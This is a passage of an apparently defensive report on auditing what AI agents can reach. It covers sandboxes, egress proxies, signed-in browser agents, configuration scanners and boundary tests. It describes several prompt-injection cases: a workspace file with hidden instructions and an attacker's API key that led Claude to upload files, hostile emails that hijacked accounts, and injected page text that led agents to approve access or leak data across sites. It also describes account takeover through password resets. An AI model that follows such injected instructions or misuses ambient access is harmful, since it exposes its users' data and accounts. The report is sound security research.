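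The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel, file system and list of processes. The only host files it originally contained were those in the chosen workspace and a folder of Claude settings. Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms. Two of them operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work if the agent gained full control of the machine's Linux system.

Cowork can make a folder available in one of three modes: read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. The assistant might get read-only access to the downloads folder and read and write access without deletion to the receipts folder. It could not then delete a receipt that it mistook for a duplicate, but it could presumably still overwrite one with the wrong contents. Anthropic notes that a file can be a link to another location, so the software must follow the link before it checks which folder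 the file is in. Otherwise, a link in a permitted folder could lead to a forbidden one.

A virtual machine doesn't solve the problem of the altered package, because the workspace is a real folder on the host, and a program on the host might run a file that the agent changed there.

In the first version of Cowork, the agent loop, which sends the conversation to the model and carries out its tool calls, also ran inside the virtual machine. No process outside the virtual machine had the authority to run a command without the sandbox. Claude Code has a process outside its sandbox that determines whether to apply the limits to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can lead this process to run a command unconfined.

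Under the stricter design, Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, and Claude could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. It considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host. Inside the virtual machine, they had been harder to audit and tended to break when it was updated. Servers that had to communicate with other programs on the computer, such as databases, could not run there at all. This change matters more for an audit because it gives the servers the full rights of the user's account. Anthropic leaves it to administrators to decide which servers to allow, and on a personal laptop the administrator is the owner.

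Other agents can also run on the host while their commands run elsewhere. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that run every command from Claude Code, Codex or a third agent, Pi, in a separate Linux system. The commands can access only the folders and network hosts that the user allows.

### Data that leaves by a permitted route

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, described earlier, Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the figure doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed in general. Anthropic notes that a human contractor would have done the same given those instructions.

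A file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach would have stopped the theft, and so would egress control that blocked the upload. Under Codex's default profile, commands can read the credentials file but cannot contact the network. Claude Code's sandbox, once the user turns it on, also leaves credential files readable. It sends connections through a proxy, a program that relays traffic and can refuse some of it. The proxy's list of allowed domains starts empty, and the user's permission mode determines what happens when a command tries to contact a host that isn't on the list. A command in Cowork's virtual machine would not have found the credentials file.

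Outside researchers reported another failure of egress control to Anthropic. Cowork's virtual machine needed access to api.anthropic.com, the address through which programs use Claude. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an API key (a password for programs) for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was approved, so the files reached the attacker's account even though, in Anthropic's words, the sandbox "worked perfectly".

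Anthropic now regards each entry on its list of allowed domains as a grant of every function the agent can reach at that domain. It had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but approving api.anthropic.com so that Claude could work had also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

The same applies to most services a user would want to allow. If the owner in the example setup approves the webmail domain so that the assistant can find receipts, a filter that checks only the domain will also let the assistant send mail to anyone. A code-hosting site that supplies software can often accept uploads too. GitLab adds that an agent that takes over an allowed service gains whatever connections that service has, so data may be able to travel beyond the listed domains.

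Anthropic fixed the flaw by checking requests as well as their destinations. A proxy inside the virtual machine now passes a request to Anthropic's API only if it carries the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. Anthropic put the proxy there because its servers could not distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests.

Other systems use a proxy to keep secrets away from the agent. In Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026), a proxy outside the sandbox adds the credential to each approved request, so the agent never holds it. An operator can also change the network rules while a sandbox is running, for example by allowing two software sites during installation and blocking all web traffic afterwards. Keeping a credential out of the sandbox prevents its theft, but the agent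 can still misuse it through any request that the proxy will forward.

Strands Box, an open-source sandbox from Amazon's cloud division AWS, adds rules about sequences of actions. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), it sends shell commands, Python code, MCP calls and network traffic through checkpoints that share one history. A rule can block outgoing web requests once the agent has used any tool to read a file from a customer-data folder. Such a rule comes closer to controlling combined permissions than a list of domains does, because it takes into account what the agent has already done.

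The shared history can have gaps, however. When an operator grants the agent direct access to a file, the operating system enforces that grant, but the history does not record reads of the file, so those reads would not trigger a rule about later web requests. Strands Box was also still a developer preview for recent Macs in October 2026.

### NVIDIA's mandatory controls

NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory for agents that run code:

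- Block network access except to known-good destinations. This makes it harder to send out data or to give an attacker remote control of the machine.
- Block writes outside the workspace. Some files elsewhere run automatically, such as the startup file of a shell, and others determine where programs send data.
- Block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are. These files can define hooks and MCP servers, which often run outside the sandbox.

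A user may approve a new network connection or an unusual write outside the workspace, but an organisation should block the most sensitive paths whatever the user says. NVIDIA allows no approval through the agent for changes to configuration files, so the user has to edit them by hand. It also objects to letting one approved exception apply to later actions.

Limits on reading are only recommended, as are keeping secrets away from the agent and regularly clearing the sandbox so that code and credentials don't accumulate. Codex's default profile has similar priorities. It blocks network access, restricts writes, protects settings and allows broad reads. These priorities make sense for a coding agent that can send data out only through the shell. In the example setup, the agent can also send data out through the browser, which the shell's network rules don't cover, so limits on reading should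 be mandatory too.

NVIDIA's controls also permit the altered copy of Prettier, because it is in the workspace and is not a configuration file. The team says the controls protect against the most serious prompt injection attacks but are not a complete defence. They do not address harm from inaccurate or manipulated output, which the team considers the user's responsibility.

### What commonly runs outside

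An audit has to establish which parts of the agent the sandbox covers, because the name of the feature may suggest more than it delivers. In Claude Code, the sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The following run outside it:

- The built-in tools for reading and editing files and for fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. A sandbox rule that denies reading a file doesn't stop the file tool from reading it, and the list of allowed domains doesn't restrict the tool that fetches web pages.
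- Hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access, as do several helper programs that Claude Code starts.
- Some shell commands run unconfined because the user has listed them as exceptions, typed them directly or agreed to a retry without the sandbox.

An owner can easily miss that the sandbox restricts the shell but not the file tool. They might add the cloud credential file to the sandbox's list of forbidden reads and confirm that a shell command can't read it. The assistant could still open the file with its file tool unless a permission rule also blocked that. A useful test would try each tool separately.

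Secrets can also enter the sandbox through environment variables, which sandboxed commands inherit from Claude Code by default. If someone starts the agent from a terminal that already has a cloud key in its environment, every command receives that key, even if the commands can't read the file it came from. Claude Code has settings to remove such variables, but the user must know about these settings.

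### Stronger isolation or more function

OpenAI argues against moving Codex's commands into containers or virtual machines because the commands would lose the user's working environment. A developer's laptop accumulates tools and settings over years, and rebuilding them in a container takes effort. Some workflows also need programs that run only on the host. If a sandbox breaks their work, users may choose full access instead. Wiesen recalls that before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, users there had to choose between full access and approving nearly every command.

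Code that runs in a container on Anthropic's servers cannot touch the user's laptop, and the container's files disappear after the session. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar arrangement for the cloud version of Codex, which works in containers that OpenAI manages. But an agent with no access to the laptop can't sort receipts stored there unless the owner uploads them.

Anthropic's experience complicates the choice of mechanism, because the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor held up while files got out through the company's own network proxy. This is one company's record, and it includes only failures that somebody noticed. Still, it suggests a tension, because the standard mechanisms are coarse and finer rules require new code that can fail. AWS engineer Marc Brooker acknowledges the same problem in Strands Box, whose interpreters and traffic filters add code that users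 must trust. A bug in that code could let an agent bypass the policy.

Strongly isolating the shell would barely hinder the expenses task. A virtual machine with read access to the downloads folder and write access to the receipts folder could rename, sort and convert the files without a network connection. The rest of the task is harder to isolate because the receipts in the mailbox and the expenses form are on remote servers, which the assistant reaches through a browser already signed in as the owner.

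## What does access to a signed-in browser add?

A signed-in browser lets an agent do almost anything the owner can do on the websites the owner has signed in to. After the owner signs in, a website usually gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request. The site's server treats any request with a valid cookie as the owner's until the session ends.

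Limits on files and processes don't restrict what an agent can do in a signed-in account, because the website grants and enforces those permissions. The laptop's kernel, like a filter that checks only domains, can block webmail entirely but can't distinguish reading a message from sending or deleting one. Cookies are also a form of ambient authority, since the browser attaches them whatever the reason for the request.

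A signed-in browser can give an agent access to a user's online accounts even when its access to the user's computer is restricted. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, cannot run code in the browser, download files or access the computer's file system. But OpenAI warns in *ChatGPT agent* that an agent signed in to websites can access emails, files and account settings, and can share those files or change those settings.

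### What the webmail session permits

In the example setup, the settings on the laptop might mention the browser tool, the approval mode and perhaps the webmail address. They would not mention any of the following, which a typical webmail session permits:

| Action | Possible result | Where a record exists |
|---|---|---|
| Read and search all mail | Disclosure of contracts, medical letters and sign-in codes | Often nowhere the owner can see |
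| Send mail as the owner | Messages to colleagues, customers or a bank | The sent folder, unless the agent deletes the message |
| Delete mail | Loss of the only copy of a receipt | The trash folder, for a time |
| Change forwarding rules | Copies of future mail go to another address | The webmail settings |
| Open password-reset links | Control of other accounts | The other services |
| Approve another app's access to the mailbox | A new permission that works without the laptop | The webmail service's list of connected apps |
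| Open services under the same login | Access to stored documents, contacts and photographs | Each service's own history |

If the browser is signed in to the owner's email, the assistant can also use password resets to get into accounts where the owner isn't signed in. It could request a reset on a shop's website, open the link that arrives by email and choose a new password. This works for every account that can be recovered through email alone, but fails where the service also requires a code from the owner's phone. If the cloud provider in the example resets passwords by email alone, the assistant could still get into the cloud account even if the credential file is blocked.

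One hostile message can be enough to compromise several accounts. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack on Anthropic's browser extension in which instructions hidden in an email let the attacker take over accounts on several platforms.

A browser agent can also create a new permission by clicking. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes experiments in which agents were given tasks that only involved reading. Text injected into a page led them to a second website, where they approved a request for access. The owner could not have found this permission in a review before the task, because it did not exist yet.

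### How an agent carries data between websites

Browsers normally keep websites apart through the same-origin policy. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an origin as the combination of a web address's scheme (such as https), host name and port number. A script from one origin cannot read data on a page from another, so a hostile page in one tab can't read the owner's mail in another.

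The policy doesn't stop people from copying text between sites, because they are presumed to know what they are doing. An agent copies automatically. What it reads on one site stays in its conversation when it moves to another, and text on the second site may lead it to paste the information there. But copying between sites is often legitimate, as when the assistant copies an amount from a webmail receipt into the expenses form.

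Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. Some test pages contained a frame, an area that displays a page from another site. Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Perplexity's Comet read the contents of these frames. Brave, Edge, Firefox and Atlas without agent mode did not. The tests recorded only what each agent did, so a refusal could reflect the model's training as well as the browser's design.

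Researchers demonstrated data theft across origins in OpenAI's Atlas browser. They found that the other three agents that read cross-origin frames also met the conditions for this theft, provided a prompt injection succeeded. In these browsers, the separation between websites therefore depends on the agent's resistance to prompt injection. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack.

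Wang, Chen and colleagues measured how often such leaks occur. They built imitations of ten kinds of website that hold private data, such as banks and mailboxes, and five kinds where an outsider could collect it, such as discussion sites and online forms. The agent first did an ordinary task with private data on one site, then another on a second site where the researchers had planted instructions to disclose the data. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the requested information.

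The results for each pair of site types add up to leaks in 99 of 150 runs (66%) for Atlas and 92 of 150 (61%) for Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the second site was an online form, Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs. Each pair had only three runs, so the totals are more informative than the result for any one pair.

Removing the planted instructions stopped the leaks between separately visited sites. But another browser, BrowserOS, leaked in every run of a test that had no attacker. The user asked for a summary of a page that contained a frame from another site, and the agent included the framed content in the summary and wrote it into a text box on the outer page.

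### The Trail of Bits assessment

In January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported successful attacks on several agentic browsers in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. The company did not name the products because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure.

The assessment divides a browser agent's surroundings into four trust zones: the conversation and the agent's local state, the outside servers that run the model, the websites that hold the user's data, and the wider internet. It then sorts unsafe movements of data between these zones into four classes:

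- INJECTION brings untrusted material into the conversation, such as the text of a stranger's PDF invoice.
- CTX_IN brings private data from a website into the conversation. Reading the owner's webmail does this.
- REV_CTX_IN uses the conversation to change the state of a website or the browser, for example by signing the user in to an account.
- CTX_OUT sends data from the conversation to the outside, which can happen when the agent merely opens a web address.

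An attack has the "lethal trifecta" when it can insert malicious content into the agent's context, bring in private data from the user's accounts, and send that data to the attacker. Even without bringing in account data, an attack can leak the conversation. Testers extracted data from websites where the user was signed in, including private Instagram information after the agent read a hostile direct message. They also made agents repeat false information, add pages to the browsing history and sign the user in to an attacker's account without the user noticing. In practice, the models' safety training did little to prevent these attacks.

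These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but they include no success rates, and readers cannot tell whether a particular browser had the flaws or still has them. Trail of Bits adds that many agentic browsers run weeks or months behind on security updates, which could let an attack spread from the agent to the browser itself. The browsers inside coding assistants have similar weaknesses. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that a web page or local file could reach the computer in all five products tested, and that two were still unfixed on October 29.

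As a quick remedy, Trail of Bits proposes running the agent's web tools in a separate browser that cannot use the owner's cookies, history or stored data. For the longer term, it proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The software would list every origin whose content has entered the conversation and count each file as its own origin. With no origins on the list, the agent could contact any site. With one, it could contact only that site. With two or more, it could make no requests, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model.

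This rule would prevent the assistant from finishing the expenses task. After reading a receipt in webmail, it could no longer contact the expenses site, and after opening two PDF files, it could not contact anything. The rule would also miss leaks within one site. Trail of Bits notes that the Instagram attack could send data out through Instagram's own chat, and an attack in webmail could similarly send data out by email.

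SOPGuard, the defence that Wang, Chen and colleagues built into BrowserOS, labels data with its origin and asks the user to confirm before the agent writes it to a different origin. It eliminated the leaks in their tests and added about 2% to 6% to the running time. In the expenses task, however, the user could get a prompt each time the agent copied an amount from webmail to the form, and would have to notice if one of those transfers contained something else.

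### How often prompt injection succeeds

Developers' own tests show large improvements in resistance to attacks. Before the 2025 pilot of Claude in Chrome, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, and attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards. With the safeguards of the time, the rate was 11.2%, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from 2026, reports a harder test with attacks from professional security testers. The test counts only attacks that reached the model. Without added safeguards, these attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Claude Opus 5. Two safeguards reduced the rate to zero for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and to 0.3% for Fable 5. One scans web content for injected instructions, and the other is the kind of action classifier that Claude Code's auto mode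 uses. Anthropic checked the remaining successful attacks by hand and judged them all low severity.

A rate of zero is hard to interpret without a sample size, and Anthropic does not give one. After n independent attempts without a success, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n, so even 300 failed attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of 1%. The attempts also used attacks Anthropic had collected, and the earlier study of 12 published defences showed that results can get much worse when attackers adapt.

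The figures also depend on the settings. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a "Skip all approvals" mode in which nothing automatically checks the agent's actions, so the best results don't apply in that mode. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives a separate figure of less than 0.08%, but that is for Opus 4.8 on a test that combines known attack techniques.

The leak rates for Atlas and Comet are much higher, but they come from different attacks, models and safeguards, and Wang, Chen and colleagues did not test Claude in Chrome. The comparison therefore can't establish which browser is safest, though it does show that one maker's low rate is weak evidence about browser agents in general.

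Google presents its safeguards in Chrome as limits around the agent and concedes that nobody has solved indirect prompt injection, according to Cyber Security 360's *Con l’architettura agentica di Chrome Enterprise il browser è un'altra cosa*. A separate model checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It sees only a description of the action, not the web page. Chrome also restricts the agent to origins relevant to the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome decides which origins are relevant and whether hostile content could influence that decision.

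### Limits on a browser agent

The available limits remove different parts of the browser's authority. The table applies each one to the expenses task.

| Limit | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate browser profile | Sessions in the owner's usual profile | Everything the webmail session permits, once the owner signs in there |
| Signed-out browsing | All existing sessions | Public pages, but no receipts from the mailbox |
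| Site list | Access to other sites | Every function of webmail and the expenses site |
| Confirmation before certain actions | Unattended use of the listed actions | Unlisted actions and careless approvals |
| Read-only access | Sending, deleting and filling in forms | Disclosure of private mail if the agent can open other addresses |
| Permissions on page elements | Use of particular text and buttons | Anything the rules overlook |

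Anthropic recommends using Claude in a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. This also limits accidental disclosure, because Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and everything visible in the screenshots becomes part of the conversation. Atlas offers a logged-out mode that ignores existing cookies.

A browser on the maker's servers starts without the owner's sessions, but it can gain its own once the owner signs in. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a form that sends the owner's password to OpenAI's cloud browser without showing it to the model. The browser then keeps the cookies, so the agent can return to the account later without knowing the password. The owner can clear these cookies for one site or all sites. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, which appears to describe an earlier version, says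 the task stops if a site requires a sign-in. An owner who relied on that description would underestimate what the agent can now reach.

The lists of actions that a browser agent must confirm or avoid can omit risky ones. Claude in Chrome always asks before granting authorisations or entering potentially sensitive information, and Anthropic prohibits it from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting emails. Google's agent stops before it completes a contract, starts a transaction or sends mass communications. Neither list includes sending a single email, which is enough to disclose a contract. Anthropic's two help pages also disagree on whether Claude may enter sensitive information with permission or not at all.

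Finer limits require knowing what a click does. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that rules about clicks and keystrokes are too low-level to be useful, and point to ceLLMate, which enforces rules on the web requests that clicks produce. Using information from the website's developers, such a rule could allow requests that open a message and block those that send one.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) instead controls access to parts of the page. A configuration file maps page elements to resources, such as the calendar for June 2026, and to actions such as read, write and create. Before the agent sees a page, AC4A covers every mapped element that the agent lacks permission for. In an Outlook demonstration, an agent with permission to read June could see that month but not July, and could not add an event. On the travel site Expedia, an agent could view flights but could not book one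 until the user granted permission for that flight.

For the expenses task, similar rules could show the receipts and hide the button that sends mail. But elements that match no rule stay visible, and a redesign of the website can make the rules block too much or too little. Sharma and Grossman consider updating the rules after such changes the main practical limitation. They were able to write a working configuration for Outlook without Microsoft's help, but their demonstrations do not measure how well the rules withstand an attacker.

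More simply, the owner could forward receipts to a second mailbox that no other account uses for password recovery, and sign the assistant's separate profile in to only that mailbox and the expenses site. The assistant could still send mail from the second address or submit a wrong form, but it could no longer read the owner's other messages or use them to reset passwords.

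## How can one find out what an agent is actually able to do?

The owner in the example setup would not know everything the agent can reach, even with a second mailbox and a separate browser profile. The agent's settings list some of its permissions, its source code determines how well the program enforces them, and its logs record part of what it has done. The owner can also test the limits by having the agent attempt something harmless that should fail.

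### Gaps between declared, effective and exercised permissions

The permissions an agent exercises are always among its effective permissions, because it can't use a permission it doesn't have. Its declared permissions may include some that it doesn't actually have and omit others that it does.

An agent can have permissions that nobody declared, such as access to a cloud account through a credential file. To find these permissions, the owner has to inspect the computer and the online accounts, because the settings don't list them.

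Permissions in D but not in E have no effect at present. For example, a rule may allow a program the owner has since uninstalled. The rule does no harm until the owner reinstalls the program, perhaps for another purpose. Declared limits can also fail, which matters more. If a sandbox rule hides the credential file only from the shell, the agent can still read it with the file tool, so that action remains in E.

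Permissions in E but not in X are unused. If the assistant has filled in expenses forms for a year without deleting an email, it probably doesn't need permission to delete emails. The owner can usually remove unused permissions with little disruption. But a month's log can miss a task that comes up once a year, so a permission the agent needs may look unnecessary. A gap in the log can also make a permission look unused when the agent has used it.

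### Where permissions come from

An agent's permissions come from many places, and its settings screen covers only some of them. Products differ, so the last column of the table is a general guide.

| Source | Example | What a settings screen usually shows |
|---|---|---|
| User settings | A rule that lets the assistant move PDF files without asking | The rule |
| Project settings | A rule in a folder the owner downloaded | The rule, if the owner has opened that folder in the agent |
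| Administrator settings | A list of folders that employees may share with the agent | A locked option, or nothing |
| Hooks | A backup at the start of each session | The command, but not what its script does |
| Skills | Instructions for the employer's expenses form | The skill's name, but often not the tools it approves in advance |
| MCP servers | The calendar server | The server and its tools, but not the rights of its process |
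| Environment variables | A cloud key in the terminal that started the agent | Nothing |
| Credential files | The cloud credential file | Nothing |
| Online accounts | The webmail session, or an app connected to the mailbox | Little or nothing, since the online service keeps the list |

User, project and administrator settings can contradict one another. Organisations use administrator settings for limits that employees should not be able to override. Among ordinary rules in Claude Code, deny rules take precedence, so adding an allow rule does not cancel an existing deny rule.

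An update can also change what a setting does. According to *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code has ignored requests for "bypassPermissions" mode in a project's own settings since version 2.1.257. The same line in the same file can therefore take effect on a laptop running an older version but not on one that has been updated.

Skills add permissions less visibly. A skill for Claude Code can list tools that the agent may use without asking while the skill runs. This approval ends with the user's next message, and deny and ask rules still apply. Other agents may treat the same list differently or ignore it. Kapner and colleagues recommend that agent programs display the effective scope of each grant, taking into account trust, deny rules and sandboxing. Until the programs do this, the owner has to work out the scope from the files and documentation.

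### What configuration scans find

A configuration scanner reads settings files and reports risky lines without running the agent. Kapner and colleagues, most of whom work at the software company Red Hat, scanned 3,171 public GitHub repositories. Of these, 511 were collections of skills and 2,660 were assembled setups, which combined at least two kinds of component, such as skills and MCP servers. The scanner found at least one of three security exposures in 409 setups (15.4%):

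- In 260 setups, an MCP server's entry named a software package without fixing its version. The same entry could start different code after an update. Among the 1,063 setups with any MCP configuration, the share was 24.5%.
- In 67 setups, the settings approved very broad commands in advance. A rule that allows Python with any arguments, for example, lets the agent run any Python program.
- In 101 setups, a skill approved similarly broad tools.

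An exposure here means a line worth reviewing. The team did not check whether anyone had exploited these lines, or whether a sandbox or another rule would have limited the damage.

The scanner also initially wrongly treated any rule that allowed the standard command "find" with any arguments as permission to run anything. The command searches for files, but certain options let it delete them or start another program. According to Claude Code's documentation, such a rule does not approve those options. Kapner and colleagues had written a second program to check the scanner, but it had the same error because both programs were based on the same mistaken idea of how Claude Code works. Correcting the error removed 62 findings, and the 15.4% figure already reflects this correction.

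Agreement between two scanners is weak evidence when the same people wrote the rules for both. The team has not tested every permission pattern against the agent's real behaviour, and it does not know how many exposures the scanner missed.

An experimental rule for finding dangerous combinations worked less well. It looked for setups in which a component that used credentials led to one that used the network, and it flagged six repositories. In five, the software was only sending a key to the service that had issued it. In the sixth, the scanner had mistaken code that counted tokens for code that accessed a credential. This is consistent with the earlier finding that most matches between permission lists are not real risks.

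Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, searched 6,145 agent configuration files in public repositories for declared limits rather than risky permissions. Of these, 31 (0.5%) declared explicit permission boundaries, compared with 33% of workflow files for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects. If this is roughly right, most of the projects with agent configuration files leave the agent's permissions to the program's defaults and the user's settings.

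The comparison is rough, however. Agent files have no common format, unlike GitHub Actions, which has a standard field for permissions, so Madatha's program could easily miss a declaration. Many of the agent files are also plain instructions to the model, where nobody would expect a permissions declaration. The paper gives the number of raw matches as 19 in one place and 37 in another. Madatha calls the result indicative and uses it to argue for a control program of his own.

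Neither study can show how common these problems are on personal laptops. Kapner and colleagues found repositories through topics, curated lists and marketplaces, so their sample over-represents people who advertise their agent setups. They also excluded repositories with few components and counted each repository once, regardless of how many people used it.

A repository usually contains project settings, but not the owner's personal settings, environment variables, signed-in browser or credential files, which also affect what an agent can do on a laptop. A scan of the example setup's project folder could find no problems even though the shell could still read the cloud credential file. Private setups could be riskier than public ones because nobody else reviews them, or safer because they are simpler, and these studies don't show which.

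### Settings that act before consent and tools that change afterwards

Opening a folder in the agent to inspect its settings can itself be risky. The hook flaw in Claude Code described earlier was one of three similar cases reported to Anthropic between mid-2025 and January 2026. In each, the program processed material from a project folder before the user had agreed to anything.

A typical victim would be a developer who downloads a project just to review a proposed change. Claude Code now asks first in all three cases. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from the same machine like requests from the internet.

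An auditor can avoid this kind of flaw by using a plain text viewer to read the files that define a project's hooks, MCP servers and permission rules before opening the project folder in any agent. This also helps with agents that first ask whether to trust a folder, because the prompt may not list the commands that a "yes" would allow.

Tools can also change after the user has approved them. The owner of a local MCP server can read its code and keep a particular version. A remote server runs on someone else's computer, and its operator can change what it does at any time. If the calendar server in the example were remote, it could work as expected during the audit and start requesting mailbox contents a month later, under the same name and approval.

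Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory and advises treating all others as untrusted. It suggests first trying an untrusted connector with fake data, in an environment where a malicious one could do little harm. This test would reveal a connector that misbehaves from the start, but not one that changes later.

A local server has this advantage only if its version is fixed. In the 260 setups with unpinned packages, the server could change much as a remote one can, although a copy stored on the computer may delay the change. Fixing the package's version doesn't fix the versions of the other packages it depends on. That requires a lockfile, which records the exact version of each.

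A tool can also stay the same while the data it returns becomes malicious. Anthropic notes that a GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still deliver a project description with hidden instructions. An audit of the connector's code would not detect those instructions.

### Auditing the agent's source code

A permission rule is only as reliable as the code that enforces it. If the code checks file paths incorrectly, a rule meant to confine the agent to the receipts folder may not do so. Such errors are common in young software. OpenClaw's developers published 602 security advisories (public notices of flaws) between 31 January and 15 May 2026.

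Zhang and colleagues built ClawAudit to find such flaws by static analysis, which examines source code without running it. They first mapped the three places where OpenClaw turns untrusted material into actions: where user input enters the program, where the program hands work to tools and skills, and where it contacts the network. From this map they derived five categories of flaw: prompt handling; tool and skill execution; permission and isolation; network communication; and authentication and authorisation.

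The researchers then studied the vulnerable code behind past advisories and wrote rules to recognise similar code. Many of the rules look for a dangerous operation in a function that lacks the expected check. ClawAudit adds 47 rules to Semgrep and 30 to CodeQL, two widely used code analysis programs.

The ClawAudit team wrote its rules from 229 advisories published before April 2026, then applied them once to 217 later ones to test them on flaws that had not influenced them. With these rules, recall, the share of known flaws that a program detects, rose from 21.7% to 66.8% for Semgrep and from 13.8% to 75.1% for CodeQL. The improvement was especially large for links that lead out of a permitted folder. Across both sets of advisories, Semgrep detected none of 15 such flaws on its own and 13 with the new rules.

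The scoring was generous. A flaw counted as detected if the program flagged anything in a file that the developers later changed to fix the flaw, even if the flagged line was unrelated.

Results on current code were much less encouraging. When Zhang and colleagues scanned OpenClaw's 16,433 program files as they stood in June 2026, each version of ClawAudit produced more than 3,400 findings. The team checked 25 from each, and only six of the 50 (12%) matched the kind of flaw the rule described. All six came from narrowly written rules, while the rules that produced the most findings yielded no matches in the sample. Even a match doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the code. ClawAudit could help OpenClaw's developers decide where to look, but they would spend most of their time on false alarms.

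Static rules also work poorly when a flaw depends on what somebody intended. In the code, a list of forbidden destinations that lacks an entry looks the same as a complete one. ClawAudit detected at most half of these flaws. The laptop's owner has the same problem, because a scanner can't detect that the cloud credential file is missing from the list of forbidden files unless someone identifies that file as sensitive.

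### Confirming flaws by running the agent

One way to reduce false alarms is to attempt each suspected attack on the real program. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, present a system that does this in three steps:

1. AgentLens builds a graph of the agent's components and the connections between them, and marks known or suspected weaknesses and the safeguards that might block an attack.
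2. It searches for paths from a place where outside material enters, such as an uploaded file, to a sensitive operation, such as running a command.
3. For each path, a language model writes a realistic task of several steps that contains a test attack. AgentLens runs the task with the agent's safeguards on and checks whether a violation occurred.

Lv and colleagues ran AgentLens on five open-source coding agents: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. It found 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, which security experts then reviewed. Twelve have received entries in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws. Auditing an agent took about 40 minutes on average.

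Several of the flaws make an agent's effective permissions differ from its declared ones, a gap that an audit needs to detect. Roo-Code could change files outside the workspace meant to contain it, and MetaGPT could read files outside its workspace. An owner who read only the workspace setting would have been wrong about what either agent could do. Other entries are less clearly permission problems, such as one in which hostile coding guidelines led the agent to write insecure database code.

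To check how many flaws AgentLens misses, the team selected 20 known, reproducible OpenClaw flaws. AgentLens found 15 and raised no false alarms. The language model that AgentLens uses, working alone, found none in one attempt and two in each of the other two. Because AgentLens missed five known flaws, a clean result would not prove that an agent is safe.

*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that inventories the parts of agents built with programming frameworks. The source code of such an agent may not make clear which tools it can use or whether it shares a memory with another agent. AgentFlow reads the code and draws a graph of agents, prompts, models, tools, memories and approval rules. It then uses the graph to produce an agent bill of materials, which lists the parts and the links between them. If an email tool always requires approval, the graph places that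 approval between the agent and the tool.

One can also search the graph for paths by which text in a prompt could influence what a sensitive tool does. AgentFlow reported such paths in 238 of 5,399 agent programs (4.4%), most often leading to a tool that sends data out. As with the closure described earlier, a model might never take these paths.

AgentFlow does not cover finished products such as Claude Code or OpenClaw, so the owner in the example could not use it. AgentLens and ClawAudit need the agent's source code and someone who can interpret the results. Most users benefit indirectly, by installing updates in which developers have fixed the flaws these tools find. An audit of a laptop should therefore record the agent's version and compare it with the published advisories.

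### Boundary tests on one's own computer

The owner can test the limits of a particular setup without attacking anything. Three harmless targets cover much of the ground:

- **A dummy file** in the same folder as the cloud credential file, containing only a random string. The real file would be a poor target, because a successful test would put its contents into the conversation and send them to the model's provider.
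- **A settings file.** The owner makes a backup and then has the agent try to add a harmless comment to its own configuration.
- **A test domain** that is not on the list of permitted sites. Ideally, the owner controls the site and can see in its records whether a request arrived.

The agent should try each target by every route it has. Suppose the owner has turned on a sandbox like Claude Code's, forbidden it to read the credential folder, and permitted only the webmail and expenses sites. The owner expects every attempt to fail. Because such a sandbox covers shell commands but not the other tools, the results might look like this invented example:

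| Route | Read the dummy file | Change the settings file | Contact the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Script started by a shell command | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| File tool | **Succeeds** | Approval prompt | Not applicable |
| Local MCP server | **Succeeds** | **Succeeds** | **Succeeds** |
| Browser | Blocked | Not applicable | **Succeeds** |

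Each success in the table is a gap between declared and effective permissions. The owner could close the first with a rule for the file tool and the last with a site list for the browser. The MCP server would need its own sandbox, or the owner could remove it.

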